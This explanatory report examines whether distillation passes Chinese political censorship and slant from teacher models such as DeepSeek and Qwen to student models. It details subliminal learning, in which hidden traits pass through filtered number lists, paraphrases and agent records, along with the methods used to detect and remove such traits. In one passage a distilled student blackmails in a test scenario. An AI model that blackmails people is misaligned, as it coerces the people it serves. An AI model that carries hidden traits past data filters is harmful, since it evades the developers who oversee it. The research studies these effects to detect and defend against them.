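How the answers were scored explains a smaller part of the difference. The classifier that Naseh and colleagues used counts only refusals and formulaic statements that don't answer the question. It doesn't count partial answers, factual errors or disclaimers, so it would miss many of the softened replies that Perplexity's judges were asked to catch. But it would catch plain apologies, which Cyberey and Evans found in at least a quarter of the answers.

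The model trained on 30 Taiwan answers could evidently skip its reasoning, since it did so even on science questions, but DeepSeek's students probably couldn't when Naseh and colleagues tested them. The gap between the Taiwan model's 95.5 per cent and the students' 0.3 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how many censored answers DeepSeek's data contained. The lower figure is best read as the censorship that remains when a student has to reason first.

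### What users saw on their own computers

People who ran the student models at home in early 2025 disagreed about whether the models were censored. In a forum thread begun by manicdave, one participant concluded that the local model was censored, but so ineffectively that a user might not notice. Another replied that these models were really Qwen or Llama, and that their refusals came mainly from the base model, though distillation added some. On this view, a Llama student could pick up censorship too, but less of it.

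The audits support part of that reply. Distillation did pass censorship to a Llama, but the empty reasoning sections and R1's stock wording suggest that distillation contributed more than the participant assumed, even in the Qwen students. It is still unclear how much censorship a Llama inherits compared with a Qwen, because Cyberey and Evans did not run their prompts on a Llama and the tests on Llamas used different prompts.

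If the start of the reply matters so much, conflicting reports are to be expected. The same model would seem fairly open to someone whose software adds the recommended line break and would refuse someone whose software omits it. *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot* (Meyer, 2025) describes a laptop test by Fortune that fits a model that censors only some of the time. Meyer found censorship much less consistent in the local student than on DeepSeek's website, where R1 began to type an answer on Tiananmen and the service then deleted it. Many early complaints concerned that website, so they are not evidence of what a student had learned.

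Users' reports are good evidence that refusals happen outside the company's servers, but they don't reliably show how often. People tend to post striking replies, seldom say exactly which student model they ran, and rarely know how their software began the model's answer.

### Which censored answers stay in the training set

The teacher's censorship rate is only one of the things that decide how many censored answers a student sees. If a developer sends N prompts, a share s of them touch on subjects the teacher censors, the teacher censors a fraction c of those, and a fraction f of the censored answers survive the filters, the number left in the training set is

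K = N · s · c · f

Suppose that 80 of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples, or one in 10,000, responded to a sensitive question, that R1 censored nine in ten of these, and that no filter caught any. The set would contain 72 censored answers. With a teacher that censored 13 per cent of the time, as V3 did on R1's prompts, it would contain about ten. If the developer left out those 80 questions, it would contain none, however censored the teacher was. In this sense the choice of prompts and filters matters more than the choice of teacher.

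One test with a newer teacher comes close to the case where s is zero. As cgorlla reports in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, the company CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to train an American model on finance tasks, with no China-sensitive material in the data. The teacher had a matched gap of about 45 points on a 100-point scale, but every student stayed within one point of its base model. A heavily censored teacher can therefore produce an uncensored student, at least when the training data contain nothing on the censored subject and the two models come from different developers.

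The value of c also depends on the task, the prompt's language and how the host begins the teacher's reply, so prompt selection involves more than deleting political questions. With R1, a developer could lower c sharply by asking only for summaries and translations of sensitive material, or by starting the reasoning section of the reply.

For R1, the most useful filter is probably to discard every answer with an empty reasoning section, since that would remove template answers as well as refusals. It could also remove some good data if R1, like its Llama student, leaves the section empty before short, harmless answers. DeepSeek can't have applied this filter thoroughly, or R1's students would not have learned to leave the section empty so often.

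The teacher DeepSeek used may also have been less censored than the R1 it released. Rager and colleagues describe R1's training as four stages, ending with a general round of reinforcement learning. If DeepSeek collected the students' training samples before that round, c could have been lower than tests of the finished R1 suggest. The set would then contain fewer censored answers, but the students' behaviour on the prompts that Cyberey and Evans used makes it unlikely that the number was negligible.

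It is harder to say how many censored answers a student can be trained on without harm. In the Taiwan experiment, the number and the share of censored answers rose together, so the results can't show which matters. If the number matters, the 72 answers in the illustration could be plenty, but if it is the share, DeepSeek's set would need about 8,000 to match the 1 per cent at which the student censored most of its Taiwan answers. Both probably matter, because training on a solved equation does little to change what the student says about Taiwan, though training on hundreds of thousands of them might gradually weaken the censorship. A developer would be unwise to assume that a big training set makes a few dozen censored answers harmless.

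Some censored answers would pass both a filter for empty reasoning and a filter for apologies. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 in Chinese on 646 politically sensitive topics and found cases where its reasoning included sensitive material that its answer left out. A filter would treat such a reply as a normal reasoning example, and a student trained on it could learn to make the same omission. The classifier that Naseh and colleagues used would probably pass many of these replies as partial answers, so a student that scores close to zero on their test may still leave out some of the information it has.

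## Traits that pass through data that never mentions them

Deleting every censored answer from a training set may not remove the teacher model's influence. A student model can acquire a trait from text that has no visible connection to that trait, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. In the best-known case, the text consists only of lists of numbers. If censorship could pass this way, a developer who used DeepSeek's models only to generate arithmetic training data might end up with a model that avoids the subject of Tiananmen Square.

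Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in July 2025 that models can pass on traits through data that never mentions them. Their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, was published in *Nature* in April 2026. Most research since then uses artificial traits, such as a love of owls, because they are easy to switch on and measure. Few tests use real censorship, and the results of two appear to conflict.

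### Numbers from a teacher that loves owls

Cloud and colleagues turned a model into a teacher, either by training it further or by giving it a system prompt saying that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. They asked the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, discarded any reply that referred to the trait or wasn't a proper list, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. Then they asked this student for its favourite animal. They trained a control student the same way on numbers from the unaltered model, to measure how much of any change came simply from training on numbers. They also tried misaligned behaviour as the trait, and computer code and written-out reasoning as the data.

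*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the animal experiment on models that anyone can download. The original experiment relied mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which outsiders can no longer fine-tune. Each teacher wrote 30,000 continuations, and the researchers trained students on 10,000 of them, with five training runs per trait. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, they confirmed the general pattern for animals, but students of teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did.

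The effect was stronger for politicians than for animals. The Qwen student trained on lists of numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. Training on the politician data also reduced Qwen's refusals to name a favourite politician, which had stood at 20 to 25 per cent.

The teacher's bias is hard to detect in the numbers. A simple classifier trained to tell the biased teacher's sequences from the control's scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A more powerful classifier might do better, but a person reading the data would have almost no chance. Restricting the teacher to one-digit numbers strengthened transfer, although the researchers had expected it to weaken transfer by leaving less room for a signal.

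Sharing a base model makes transfer much more likely but doesn't guarantee it. When the teacher continued chess openings instead of number lists, the effect was generally weaker. Google's Gemma-3-4B showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral-8B, from the French company Mistral, showed almost none on any trait or task, although its teachers and students were the same model. According to a Nature Asia press notice, Cloud and colleagues had found the effect mainly when teacher and student were the same model, and they also cautioned that favourite animals and trees are simple traits.

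### The theorem and its need for shared weights

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, imitating a teacher on any data at all pulls a student towards the teacher's trait. Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start from, and let f(θ, x) be the scores that a model with weights θ gives to the possible next tokens after a text x. Let L_T be a loss that is low when a model has the trait. The teacher acquires the trait by taking a small training step:

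θ_T = θ₀ + ε·d, where d = −∇L_T(θ₀)

Here ε is a small number and d is the direction in which L_T falls fastest. The student also starts at θ₀ and takes one small step, s, that brings its outputs closer to the teacher's on some set of texts. These can be number lists, code or anything else. To a first approximation, the theorem states that

s · d ≥ 0, and therefore L_T(θ₀ + s) ≤ L_T(θ₀)

The student's training update never points away from the teacher's, so learning to write numbers like a teacher that prefers owls can't reduce the student's preference for owls and usually increases it slightly.

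The reason is easiest to see when the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let J(x) be the table of how much each output on x changes when each weight changes a little. Because the teacher has moved only by ε·d, its outputs differ from the student's by about ε·J(x)d. Gradient descent with a small step size η then moves the student by

s = η·ε · average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)d

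Multiplying by d gives

s · d = η·ε · average of ‖J(x)d‖²

An average of squares can't be negative, and it is zero only if the new trait leaves the teacher's outputs on those texts unchanged, to this level of approximation. The usual loss on log-probabilities weights the average but does not change its sign.

The proof depends on the shared weights in two places. If the student starts from different weights, φ₀, the difference between its outputs and the teacher's includes every difference between the two base models, which is normally far larger than the small change due to the trait. The student's step also depends on how its own outputs respond to its own weights, which need not resemble how the teacher's respond. The square in the last formula therefore becomes a product of two unrelated quantities, and that product can be positive or negative. If the models have different architectures,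 the direction d doesn't exist in the student. A trait might still cross between such models, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

The subliminal learning theorem covers one small training step and gives the direction of that step but not its size, whereas real training takes many steps on sampled and filtered text. Ministral can satisfy the theorem and still change too little for anyone to notice. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to a teacher that gets its trait from a system prompt, because the prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights. Graphcore Research's *Subliminal Learning* therefore overstates the result when it says that the effect occurs in all neural networks with a shared starting point and that the student learns all of the teacher's traits.

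### How a preference gets into the numbers

Zur and colleagues offered one of the first explanations, called token entanglement. A language model computes all its next-token probabilities from the same internal values, so raising the probability of one token can raise that of an unrelated one. If a number is entangled with "owl", a teacher model that favours owls will write that number slightly more often, and a student model that learns to write it will become more likely to say "owl".

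Schrodi and colleagues then found that traits still transferred when they trained only on numbers without such couplings. They traced the signal to divergence tokens, the scattered positions where teachers with different preferences would write different next tokens. At all other positions, a teacher that prefers owls and one that prefers cats would write the same token, so the student can't learn from those positions which one taught it.

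Both accounts locate the signal without explaining how it turns back into a preference. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, who summarise the two earlier studies, propose an answer. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal activations, pushes its behaviour in some direction. If h is the model's activations and x an ordinary prompt, the teacher's vector is

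v_teacher = average over x of [ h(owl system prompt + x) − h(neutral system prompt + x) ]

The student's vector, v_student, is the average change in its activations on the same neutral prompt from before to after training on the teacher's numbers. This vector turned steadily towards the teacher's during training. For students trained on neutral numbers, the similarity to the teacher's vector stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction.

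Blank and colleagues then removed the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing its numbers, with the owl prompt still in place, and almost none of the trait passed to the student. When they used the vector in place of the prompt, the trait did pass. In the finished student, resetting the activations along its own vector to their original values removed more than half of the trait behaviour. Some of the effect remains unexplained, but these interventions are much better evidence than a correlation would be.

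This account also predicts which traits transfer. Across 16 animals, the preferences that researchers could induce by adding a vector were mostly the ones that students picked up from numbers. Neither method worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. The account also explains why traits fail to pass between different models. Adding a model's own vector made the numbers from its biased copy easier to predict, but adding the corresponding vector from OLMo, an American open model, made Qwen's numbers harder to predict. Each model stores the idea of an owl differently, so the traces that the idea leaves in a list of numbers do little to convey it to another model.

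It is uncertain whether political censorship would pass through unrelated data as a love of owls does. Cyberey and Evans got a DeepSeek student past some of its censorship by adjusting its activations, which suggests that a vector captures at least part of the behaviour. But an owl prompt is active even while the teacher writes numbers, whereas censorship may only be active when a sensitive subject appears. A teacher doing arithmetic might therefore leave much weaker traces of censorship in its outputs.

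The training method also affects the risk. Blank and colleagues saw subliminal learning only with low-rank training, which freezes the original weights and learns a small set of adjustments to them, and not when they updated all the weights. It also required an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the update to each weight. Plain gradient descent did not produce it because a few very large gradients overwhelmed the small, consistent signal. Adam is standard, so almost no developers avoid the risk through their choice of optimiser, but those who update all the weights may face much less of it.

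### Paraphrases and leaky filters

Developers often have a model reword existing text instead of writing new text. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that the model's paraphrases can still pass a trait to a student model trained on them, even when the text expresses the opposite preference. Keyword searches and a language-model judge had removed cues to the trait and checked that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. A developer could therefore verify every statement in a set of paraphrases and still pass on a trait of the model that wrote them.

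Two sets of text can pass a content filter and still be distinguishable. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) used records of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. After filtering, a classifier that only counted words could perfectly separate the biased teacher's records from the base model's. The biased teacher's plans were about 9 to 14 words long, against 65 or 66 for the base model's, and always opened with a command. A developer who compared the two sets would notice the difference, but couldn't tell from the short plans which unsafe habit the teacher has.

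The filter in that study removed between 39 and 84 per cent of the biased teacher's records, depending on the case, and almost none of the base model's. Two results suggest that this selection did not create the effect. With larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the filter kept most of the data and the behaviour still transferred. The actions left in the biased data were also milder than the base model's, so a student that just copied them should have become more cautious.

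Some transfer described as subliminal may come from references that a filter missed. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) added a language-model judge to its screening because a text can describe an animal without naming it. The judge flagged 0.29 per cent of texts when the teacher had a preference and 0.09 per cent when it had none, a difference of about one text in 500. A leak of this size might have some effect, since one censored answer in 100 had a large effect in the Taiwan experiment, but such references are far less likely in number lists than in prose.

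### Holding the student back, and finding the trait

If the student picks up the trait early in training, one remedy is to restrain it at that stage. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty for departing from the base model's probabilities:

loss = imitation loss + λ(t) · D_KL(base ‖ student)

Here the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, compares the student with an earlier version of itself. The penalty's weight, λ, stays at 1 for the first of three passes over the data, then falls steadily to zero so that the student can learn the task.

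Across five models, training on numbers from a biased teacher raised the probability of naming the target animal by an average of 3.0 percentage points, and the penalty cut this rise to 0.2. When the training data was written-out solutions to school mathematics problems, the penalty cut the rise from 3.3 points to 0.85. The students' mathematics scores still improved by an average of 22.2 points with the penalty, compared with 23.0 without it, although Llama-3-8B's gain shrank by 7.3 points. The penalty was less effective for Gemma, whose preference for the animal still rose by 4.1 points, down from 13.3.

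A penalty applied only near the end of training did worse than one applied at the start. Paraphrasing the prompts left much of the trait in place, and freezing some of the model's layers reduced the trait only partly while making the student worse at mathematics. Because the penalty keeps a student close to its base model, it would preserve any censorship already present in a Chinese-made base.

A developer might prefer to find out what is in the data before training on it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, start from the fact that a system prompt shaped the teacher's answers. They keep the model fixed and search for the system prompt that makes the data most probable. In theory, with enough unfiltered samples, no prompt can fit better than the one that generated them, because the loss for any prompt r is

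loss(r) = constant + average over x of D_KL( p(· | x, true prompt) ‖ p(· | x, r) )

and the divergence is zero when r is the true prompt. In practice, their method first learns a string of numbers that plays the role of a prompt, then asks the model to put it into words and keeps the sentences that best fit the data. From number lists alone, it recovered a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs.

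The method sometimes found the trait in data that had not changed the student. Hu and colleagues then made small changes to the training, such as adding meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, and students that had seemed immune began to acquire the trait. This makes a case like Ministral's less reassuring, since a student may fail to learn a trait because of how it was trained, even though the data still carry the signal.

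Hu and colleagues' method suits traits that a short prompt can describe. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for the trait in the student's weights instead. They use several datasets from the same teacher, each on a different task. The task-related weight changes differ between datasets, but the teacher's trait is present in all of them, so the weight changes they have in common should correspond to the trait. One can then amplify these shared changes to see what they do, or remove them. The method identified animal preferences without advance knowledge of them and removed them with almost no loss in task performance. It assumes that the teacher and student share a base model, so it wouldn't help someone distilling DeepSeek into a Llama model.

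### DeepSeek as a finance teacher

CTGT's finance experiment tested whether censorship can pass through unrelated data. The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the student was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight American model from OpenAI. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) put 304 questions to the teacher, the student and GPT-OSS-120B before this training. They ran DeepSeek's weights themselves so that a hosting company's filters wouldn't affect the results.

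The questions form 152 pairs, each matching a subject that is sensitive in China with a similar case elsewhere. The Tiananmen massacre is paired with the Gwangju massacre in South Korea, Taiwan with Kosovo, and labour transfers in Xinjiang with forced cotton-picking in Uzbekistan. Half the pairs are political. The other half are economic, since a bank would care whether its model glossed over losses to depositors. One of these pairs a freeze on deposits at village banks in Henan with the seizure of deposits in Cyprus.

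Four models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the four scores. If cᵢ is the score on the Chinese question in pair i and kᵢ the score on its partner, the matched gap over n pairs is

G = (1/n) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − kᵢ)

As with refusal rates, a large positive gap suggests that a model avoids Chinese subjects in particular. cgorlla reports that the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.948 with 96 human scores.

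The researchers illustrate the method with two famines. When asked what caused mass starvation during the Great Leap Forward, DeepSeek cited bad weather and agricultural mismanagement, gave no death toll and praised the government's later commitment to food security. Asked about the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine in the 1930s, it named Stalin and forced collectivisation and gave a death toll of three to five million. The judges gave the first answer scores of 35, 30, 40 and 8, and the second 72, 90, 90 and 74. The student's answer on the Great Leap Forward described the People's Communes and inflated grain quotas, and scored 88, 100, 92 and 87.

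In this example a high score means an open answer, but in the results table a high score means a censored one. If the second scale is simply 100 minus the first, DeepSeek's averages become 71.75 for the Great Leap Forward and 18.5 for the Holodomor, a gap of about 53 points. That is close to its overall result on the 76 political pairs:

| Model | Chinese questions | Partner questions | Matched gap | Valid pairs |
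|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 | 76 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untouched | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 | 74 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, taught by itself | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 | 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, taught by DeepSeek | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 | 73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, untouched | 28.35 | 30.32 | +3.74 | 36 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, taught by itself | 28.02 | 29.58 | −3.16 | 33 |

The student taught by DeepSeek was, if anything, slightly less evasive about China than its base. The two differed by 1.8 points on the political pairs, slightly more than the one point that cgorlla claims. On all 152 pairs, DeepSeek itself had a gap of about 32 points, while the three large American models had gaps between 2.6 and 3.9.

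The untouched 20B model's two averages differ by about −2, yet its matched gap is +3.74. Perhaps the averages include every valid answer, while the gap includes only pairs in which both answers were valid, fewer than half of the total. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main result, because neither 20B model in the table was trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

### What could explain the null result

DeepSeek and GPT-OSS start from different weights, so the shared-weights theorem gives no reason to expect transfer, as cgorlla says. But the experiment also used very little training data. A commenter in that discussion quotes counts from the write-up, including 176 examples of one kind and 181 retained answers of another. Van der Weijden and colleagues used 10,000 examples per student, more than 50 times either count. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More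 Recoverable* (2026) gives another reason to think quantity matters.

The student may also have learned little of anything from DeepSeek. The CTGT team trained another copy of GPT-OSS-120B on its own solutions, corrected after a hint at the point where it had gone wrong, and this copy did as well at finance as the one taught by DeepSeek. The training concentrated on short corrections of about 100 tokens to the student's own work, which left much less of the teacher's writing to imitate than thousands of complete answers would have.

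CTGT has an interest in the outcome because it sells distilled models to regulated firms, although Semafor reports that those it ships to customers don't use Chinese models. Semafor adds that the study covers only one pairing of models and doesn't establish why the censorship failed to carry over. CTGT did publish LineageEval, which contains all the prompts, the judges' instructions and the evaluation code, so anyone can run the same test on another model. The student taught by DeepSeek is harder to check. Yu and colleagues say they are releasing the models, but cgorlla lists only a 20B finance model as open weights and offers the 120B models through a website that allows a few queries.

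The result is useful to a firm that wants a few hundred finance corrections from DeepSeek for an American model, but it does not support a general claim that censorship fails to transfer through distillation.

### Qwen's censorship in a Llama student

A broader set of prompts gave the opposite result. In *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, Conmy (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on Qwen3.5-9B's answers to 20,000 prompts of the kind that developers use for general post-training. A separate model screened the data and flagged only four examples as sensitive in China, which Conmy removed. The trained Llama still denied about 35 per cent of the documented facts in a test on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs, compared with about 44 per cent for Qwen and 1 per cent for the original Llama.

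Part of that rise might come simply from Llama learning to answer like a chatbot, since the original model had only been pre-trained. A further experiment makes this unlikely to be the main cause. Conmy added 660 questions about China to the same 20,000 examples. When the added questions came with honest answers from Google's Gemma, the student denied only about 5 per cent of the facts, although it had learned its chatbot manner mostly from Qwen. When they came with Qwen's answers, it denied 48 per cent.

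Conmy was following up a study by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026). SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is training on example answers. By Conmy's account, they found that students inherit traits such as expressions of distress from their teachers, and that deleting the examples that show the trait generally doesn't prevent this. Conmy saw the same pattern in a test scenario where a student of Gemma resorted to blackmail in about 26 per cent of runs, up from 5 per cent before training. Deleting the role-play prompts from the student's training data made no difference, but replacing Gemma's answers to them with another model's cut the rate to 8.7 per cent.

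This transfer is probably not subliminal learning in the narrow sense, since Qwen and Llama have different weights. The student may be generalising from something that a topic filter does not remove. Conmy mentions later, unpublished work suggesting that answers on general politics might be responsible. Hu and colleagues cite research in which traits also passed between other pairs of models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. *Imprinting* (2026) trained students on different teachers' answers to the same science and mathematics questions, and reports that the choice of teacher can affect how a student weighs human welfare against an operational goal.

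Teacher and student had different base models in both experiments, so the breadth and amount of data seem a better explanation for the disagreement with CTGT. Twenty thousand answers on many subjects show a student much more of its teacher's general outlook than a few hundred corrections in finance. GPT-OSS also had settled ways of answering political questions from OpenAI's post-training, while Conmy's Llama had none. Conmy's work is an informal post that tested this trait in one small model, so the 35 per cent figure needs repeating, but it is enough to show that a student can inherit censorship even when its base model differs from its teacher's and the topic has been filtered out of the data.

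Nobody has yet run a convincing test with natural censorship and a shared base. cgorlla plans to try a Chinese teacher with a Qwen base. Conmy ran a similar test but learned little, because the Qwen base already censored Chinese subjects before distillation. A cleaner design would train one copy of an uncensored model, such as a Llama, to censor. That copy would then teach another copy only mathematics.

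## Political slant in answers that are not refusals

When researchers asked a DeepSeek model about detention camps for Uyghurs, it claimed there was no evidence that the camps existed. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a model distilled from it answered that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". DeepSeek's reply contains no apology, so a count of refusals would miss it, as it would R1's template answers. Because the reply also addresses the question, it is harder to catch than a template answer, and a developer is more likely to leave it in a training set.

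### How an answer slants

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine open-weight models that accept images as well as text, seven of them Chinese. They collected 21,708 answers about politically sensitive pictures and subjects, and listed in advance the facts a faithful answer should contain. They called an answer slanted if, compared with those facts, it promoted the Chinese government's account.

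About three quarters of the slanted answers replaced the subject with something harmless, often in official vocabulary. A column of tanks in Beijing became a "military parade", a detention facility became a "vocational skills education and training center", and Taiwan's flag became "a flag of Taiwan Province". About half endorsed an official position outright, such as by stating that China is a country ruled by law. About 15 per cent deflected, either by pointing to another country's faults or through false balance, presenting a documented event as a matter of opinion. Many answers did more than one of these things.

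Omission is harder to interpret, because almost 85 per cent of all answers left out an expected fact or got one wrong, and the rate was high for models from every country. A model that describes a photograph of a protest without naming the protest may have failed to recognise it. Matched questions are more informative, because a model that gives a death toll for the Soviet famine but not for the Chinese one can evidently identify death tolls as relevant.

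An answer can also report its sources accurately and still be one-sided because they all take the same side. This is a particular problem for models that search the news before they answer. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) examines this problem using a collection of 118 million state-media articles. Because the slant may come from the search results, a tester who wants to find out what a student learned in training should switch web search off.

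Searching for refusal phrases found 73 per cent of the refusals in Yang and colleagues' data but only 4.6 per cent of the slanted answers. Three detectors based on wording and length, used together, still missed 83.5 per cent of the slant. The four generations of Alibaba's Qwen in the study show how misleading a refusal count can be:

| Model | Refusals (%) | Slanted answers (%) | Median length (Chinese or English characters) |
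|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0 | 4.8 | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0 | 21.4 | 893 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6 | 33.0 | 806 |

Qwen3-VL-8B refused the fewest prompts of the four models, but more than a fifth of its answers were slanted. Yang and colleagues describe the trend as censorship migrating from refusal to reframing. Such a shift can explain only a small part of the increase in slant, since refusals fell by 4.4 percentage points between the first and last models while slanted answers rose by 28.2. Most of the new slant must have appeared in answers to prompts that the oldest model didn't refuse. The newer models also write about four times as much, which makes an official phrase more likely to appear, and the four models differ in size and design.

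Chinese rules give companies a reason to prefer slanted answers to refusals. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, describe the Basic Safety Requirements that a national standards committee published in February 2024. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions in one test and no more than 5 per cent in another. In a third test, which covers "socialist core values" among other subjects, at least 90 per cent of what it writes must be acceptable. A model that refused every political question would fail, so the company has to teach it to answer some of them acceptably.

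### Judges and stance scales

Yang and colleagues used two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to judge every answer, and three human experts to label a sample of 200. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.97 on refusals but only 0.39 on slant, where 1 is perfect agreement. When Opus called an answer slanted, a majority of the experts agreed 86 per cent of the time, but Opus found only 44 per cent of the answers that a majority considered slanted. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 95 and 46 per cent.

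The published rates are therefore probably too low. A rough correction is

true rate ≈ measured rate × precision ÷ recall

where precision is the share of the judge's flags that are right and recall is the share of slanted answers it finds. Opus flagged 10.9 per cent of all answers, which would become about 21 per cent. The correction is only approximate because the 200 answers weren't a simple random sample.

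The judge may not miss slant equally often in each model, which would make comparisons between models less reliable. The Chinese models slanted their answers 3.2 times as often as the others according to Opus's labels, but 1.6 times as often according to GPT-5.5's. With only two non-Chinese models in the study, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

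A stance scale avoids judging free text by asking a model how strongly it agrees with a statement. The difficulty is that some models agree with almost anything. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, deal with this by asking each question in two opposite forms. One statement holds that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and its partner swaps "preserve" and "undermine". They convert each answer to a score from −2, the most favourable to China, to +2, the most favourable to the United States. If a is the average score on the original statement and r the average on the reversed one, then

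net stance = (a + r) / 2 and swing = |a − r| / 2

A model that agrees with both forms of a statement might score +1 and −1, for a net stance of zero and a swing of 1. One that agrees with the first and disagrees with the second would score +1 on both, for a net stance of 1 and no swing. Mistral Small, from France, agreed with statements more readily than any other model in the study, but its net stance was close to zero. Qwen3.6 Plus had the same swing of 0.22 but a net stance of −0.73, so a habit of agreeing doesn't fully explain its lean towards China.

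Zero on this scale is the midpoint between two positions, which may not be the accurate answer. On the dollar's dominance and the BRICS group of emerging economies, the American models averaged −1.02 and the Chinese models −1.16. Both groups may share a bias, or the evidence may favour the side they lean towards. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* has a similar limitation, since it measures how far a model departs from a mostly Western group, and a different group could give a different result. Scales like these are useful for comparing models, but judging accuracy still requires checking the answers against the historical record.

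### Chinese models retrained in Japan

Ito and Takaguchi found 19 models that six Japanese companies had derived from Chinese models, most of them directly from Alibaba's Qwen. A few were built on models that DeepSeek had trained on its own model's outputs, so they could carry traits from both Alibaba and DeepSeek. Some of the companies' models were registered as "domestic base models" in projects run by Japan's economy ministry and a national research agency, a label that Ito and Takaguchi say requires caution.

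Ito and Takaguchi tested 25 models: 17 Chinese models, four Llamas and four unnamed Japanese derivatives of Qwen. The 300 questions came from a test set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University had published to help developers prepare for the safety requirements. There were 100 questions each on overthrowing the state, damage to national security or image, and separatism. Ito and Takaguchi asked them in simplified Chinese, told the models to answer in Chinese and cut each answer off at 100 tokens. They then searched the answers for phrases of refusal, such as "I cannot answer", and of reservation, such as "As an AI language model".

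The Chinese models refused or expressed a reservation in 40.7 per cent of their answers, the Japanese derivatives in 11.7 per cent and the Llamas in 5.8 per cent. Two of the four derivatives scored zero, one 11 per cent and one 35.7 per cent. All four had continued pre-training on Japanese text, and Ito and Takaguchi could not tell why it removed so many more refusals and reservations from two of them. Without the models' names, readers can't compare each one with its own Qwen base, so the study doesn't establish how far any of their rates fell.

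These figures also don't measure political slant. The clearest evidence of inherited politics is in two answers that Ito and Takaguchi quote. One derivative's answer was that "Taiwan is an inseparable part of China", with a citation of the Chinese constitution. The other derivative's answer described the Uyghur independence movement as "illegal, violent and destructive". Neither quoted passage contains a refusal, so the phrase search would miss both. However, Ito and Takaguchi also read individual answers from the two derivatives that scored zero, and report that much of the political character had disappeared from those too.

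Many of the questions would make a cautious model hesitate for reasons other than protecting the Chinese government. One asked how to use false information to build support for Uyghur independence. There is no reason to expect Llama 2 13B to protect the Chinese government, yet it scored 21.3 per cent and accounts for nearly all of the Llamas' average. The original Llama models often produced barely relevant text, which the search counted as answering. The quoted answers are good evidence that official positions can survive retraining in another country, though the percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens.

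CAISI's count of party talking points would suit the question better, since it includes fluent, complete answers. But CAISI's September 2025 audit included no derivatives. It compared DeepSeek's own models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). NIST (2025), CAISI's parent agency, notes that the December audit used a larger set of questions, so the two audits' scores aren't comparable. Evidence on state narratives in derivative models remains thin, and running CAISI's questions on a Japanese derivative and its Qwen base would improve it considerably.

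### State media in general training data

A model can favour Beijing without a Chinese developer, base model or teacher, because the web it learned from contains a great deal of Chinese state media. This is the main alternative to inheritance as an explanation for slant. Osmonbekov's *AI models can’t hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (2026), published in *Fortune*, reports evidence for it, including results from GPT-4o and Claude Opus. The article is based on *State media control influences large language models* by Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), published in *Nature*.

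Waight and colleagues collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and about 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's thought. They then searched for long passages from these articles in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents matched, or 1.64 per cent, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still train on most of the material.

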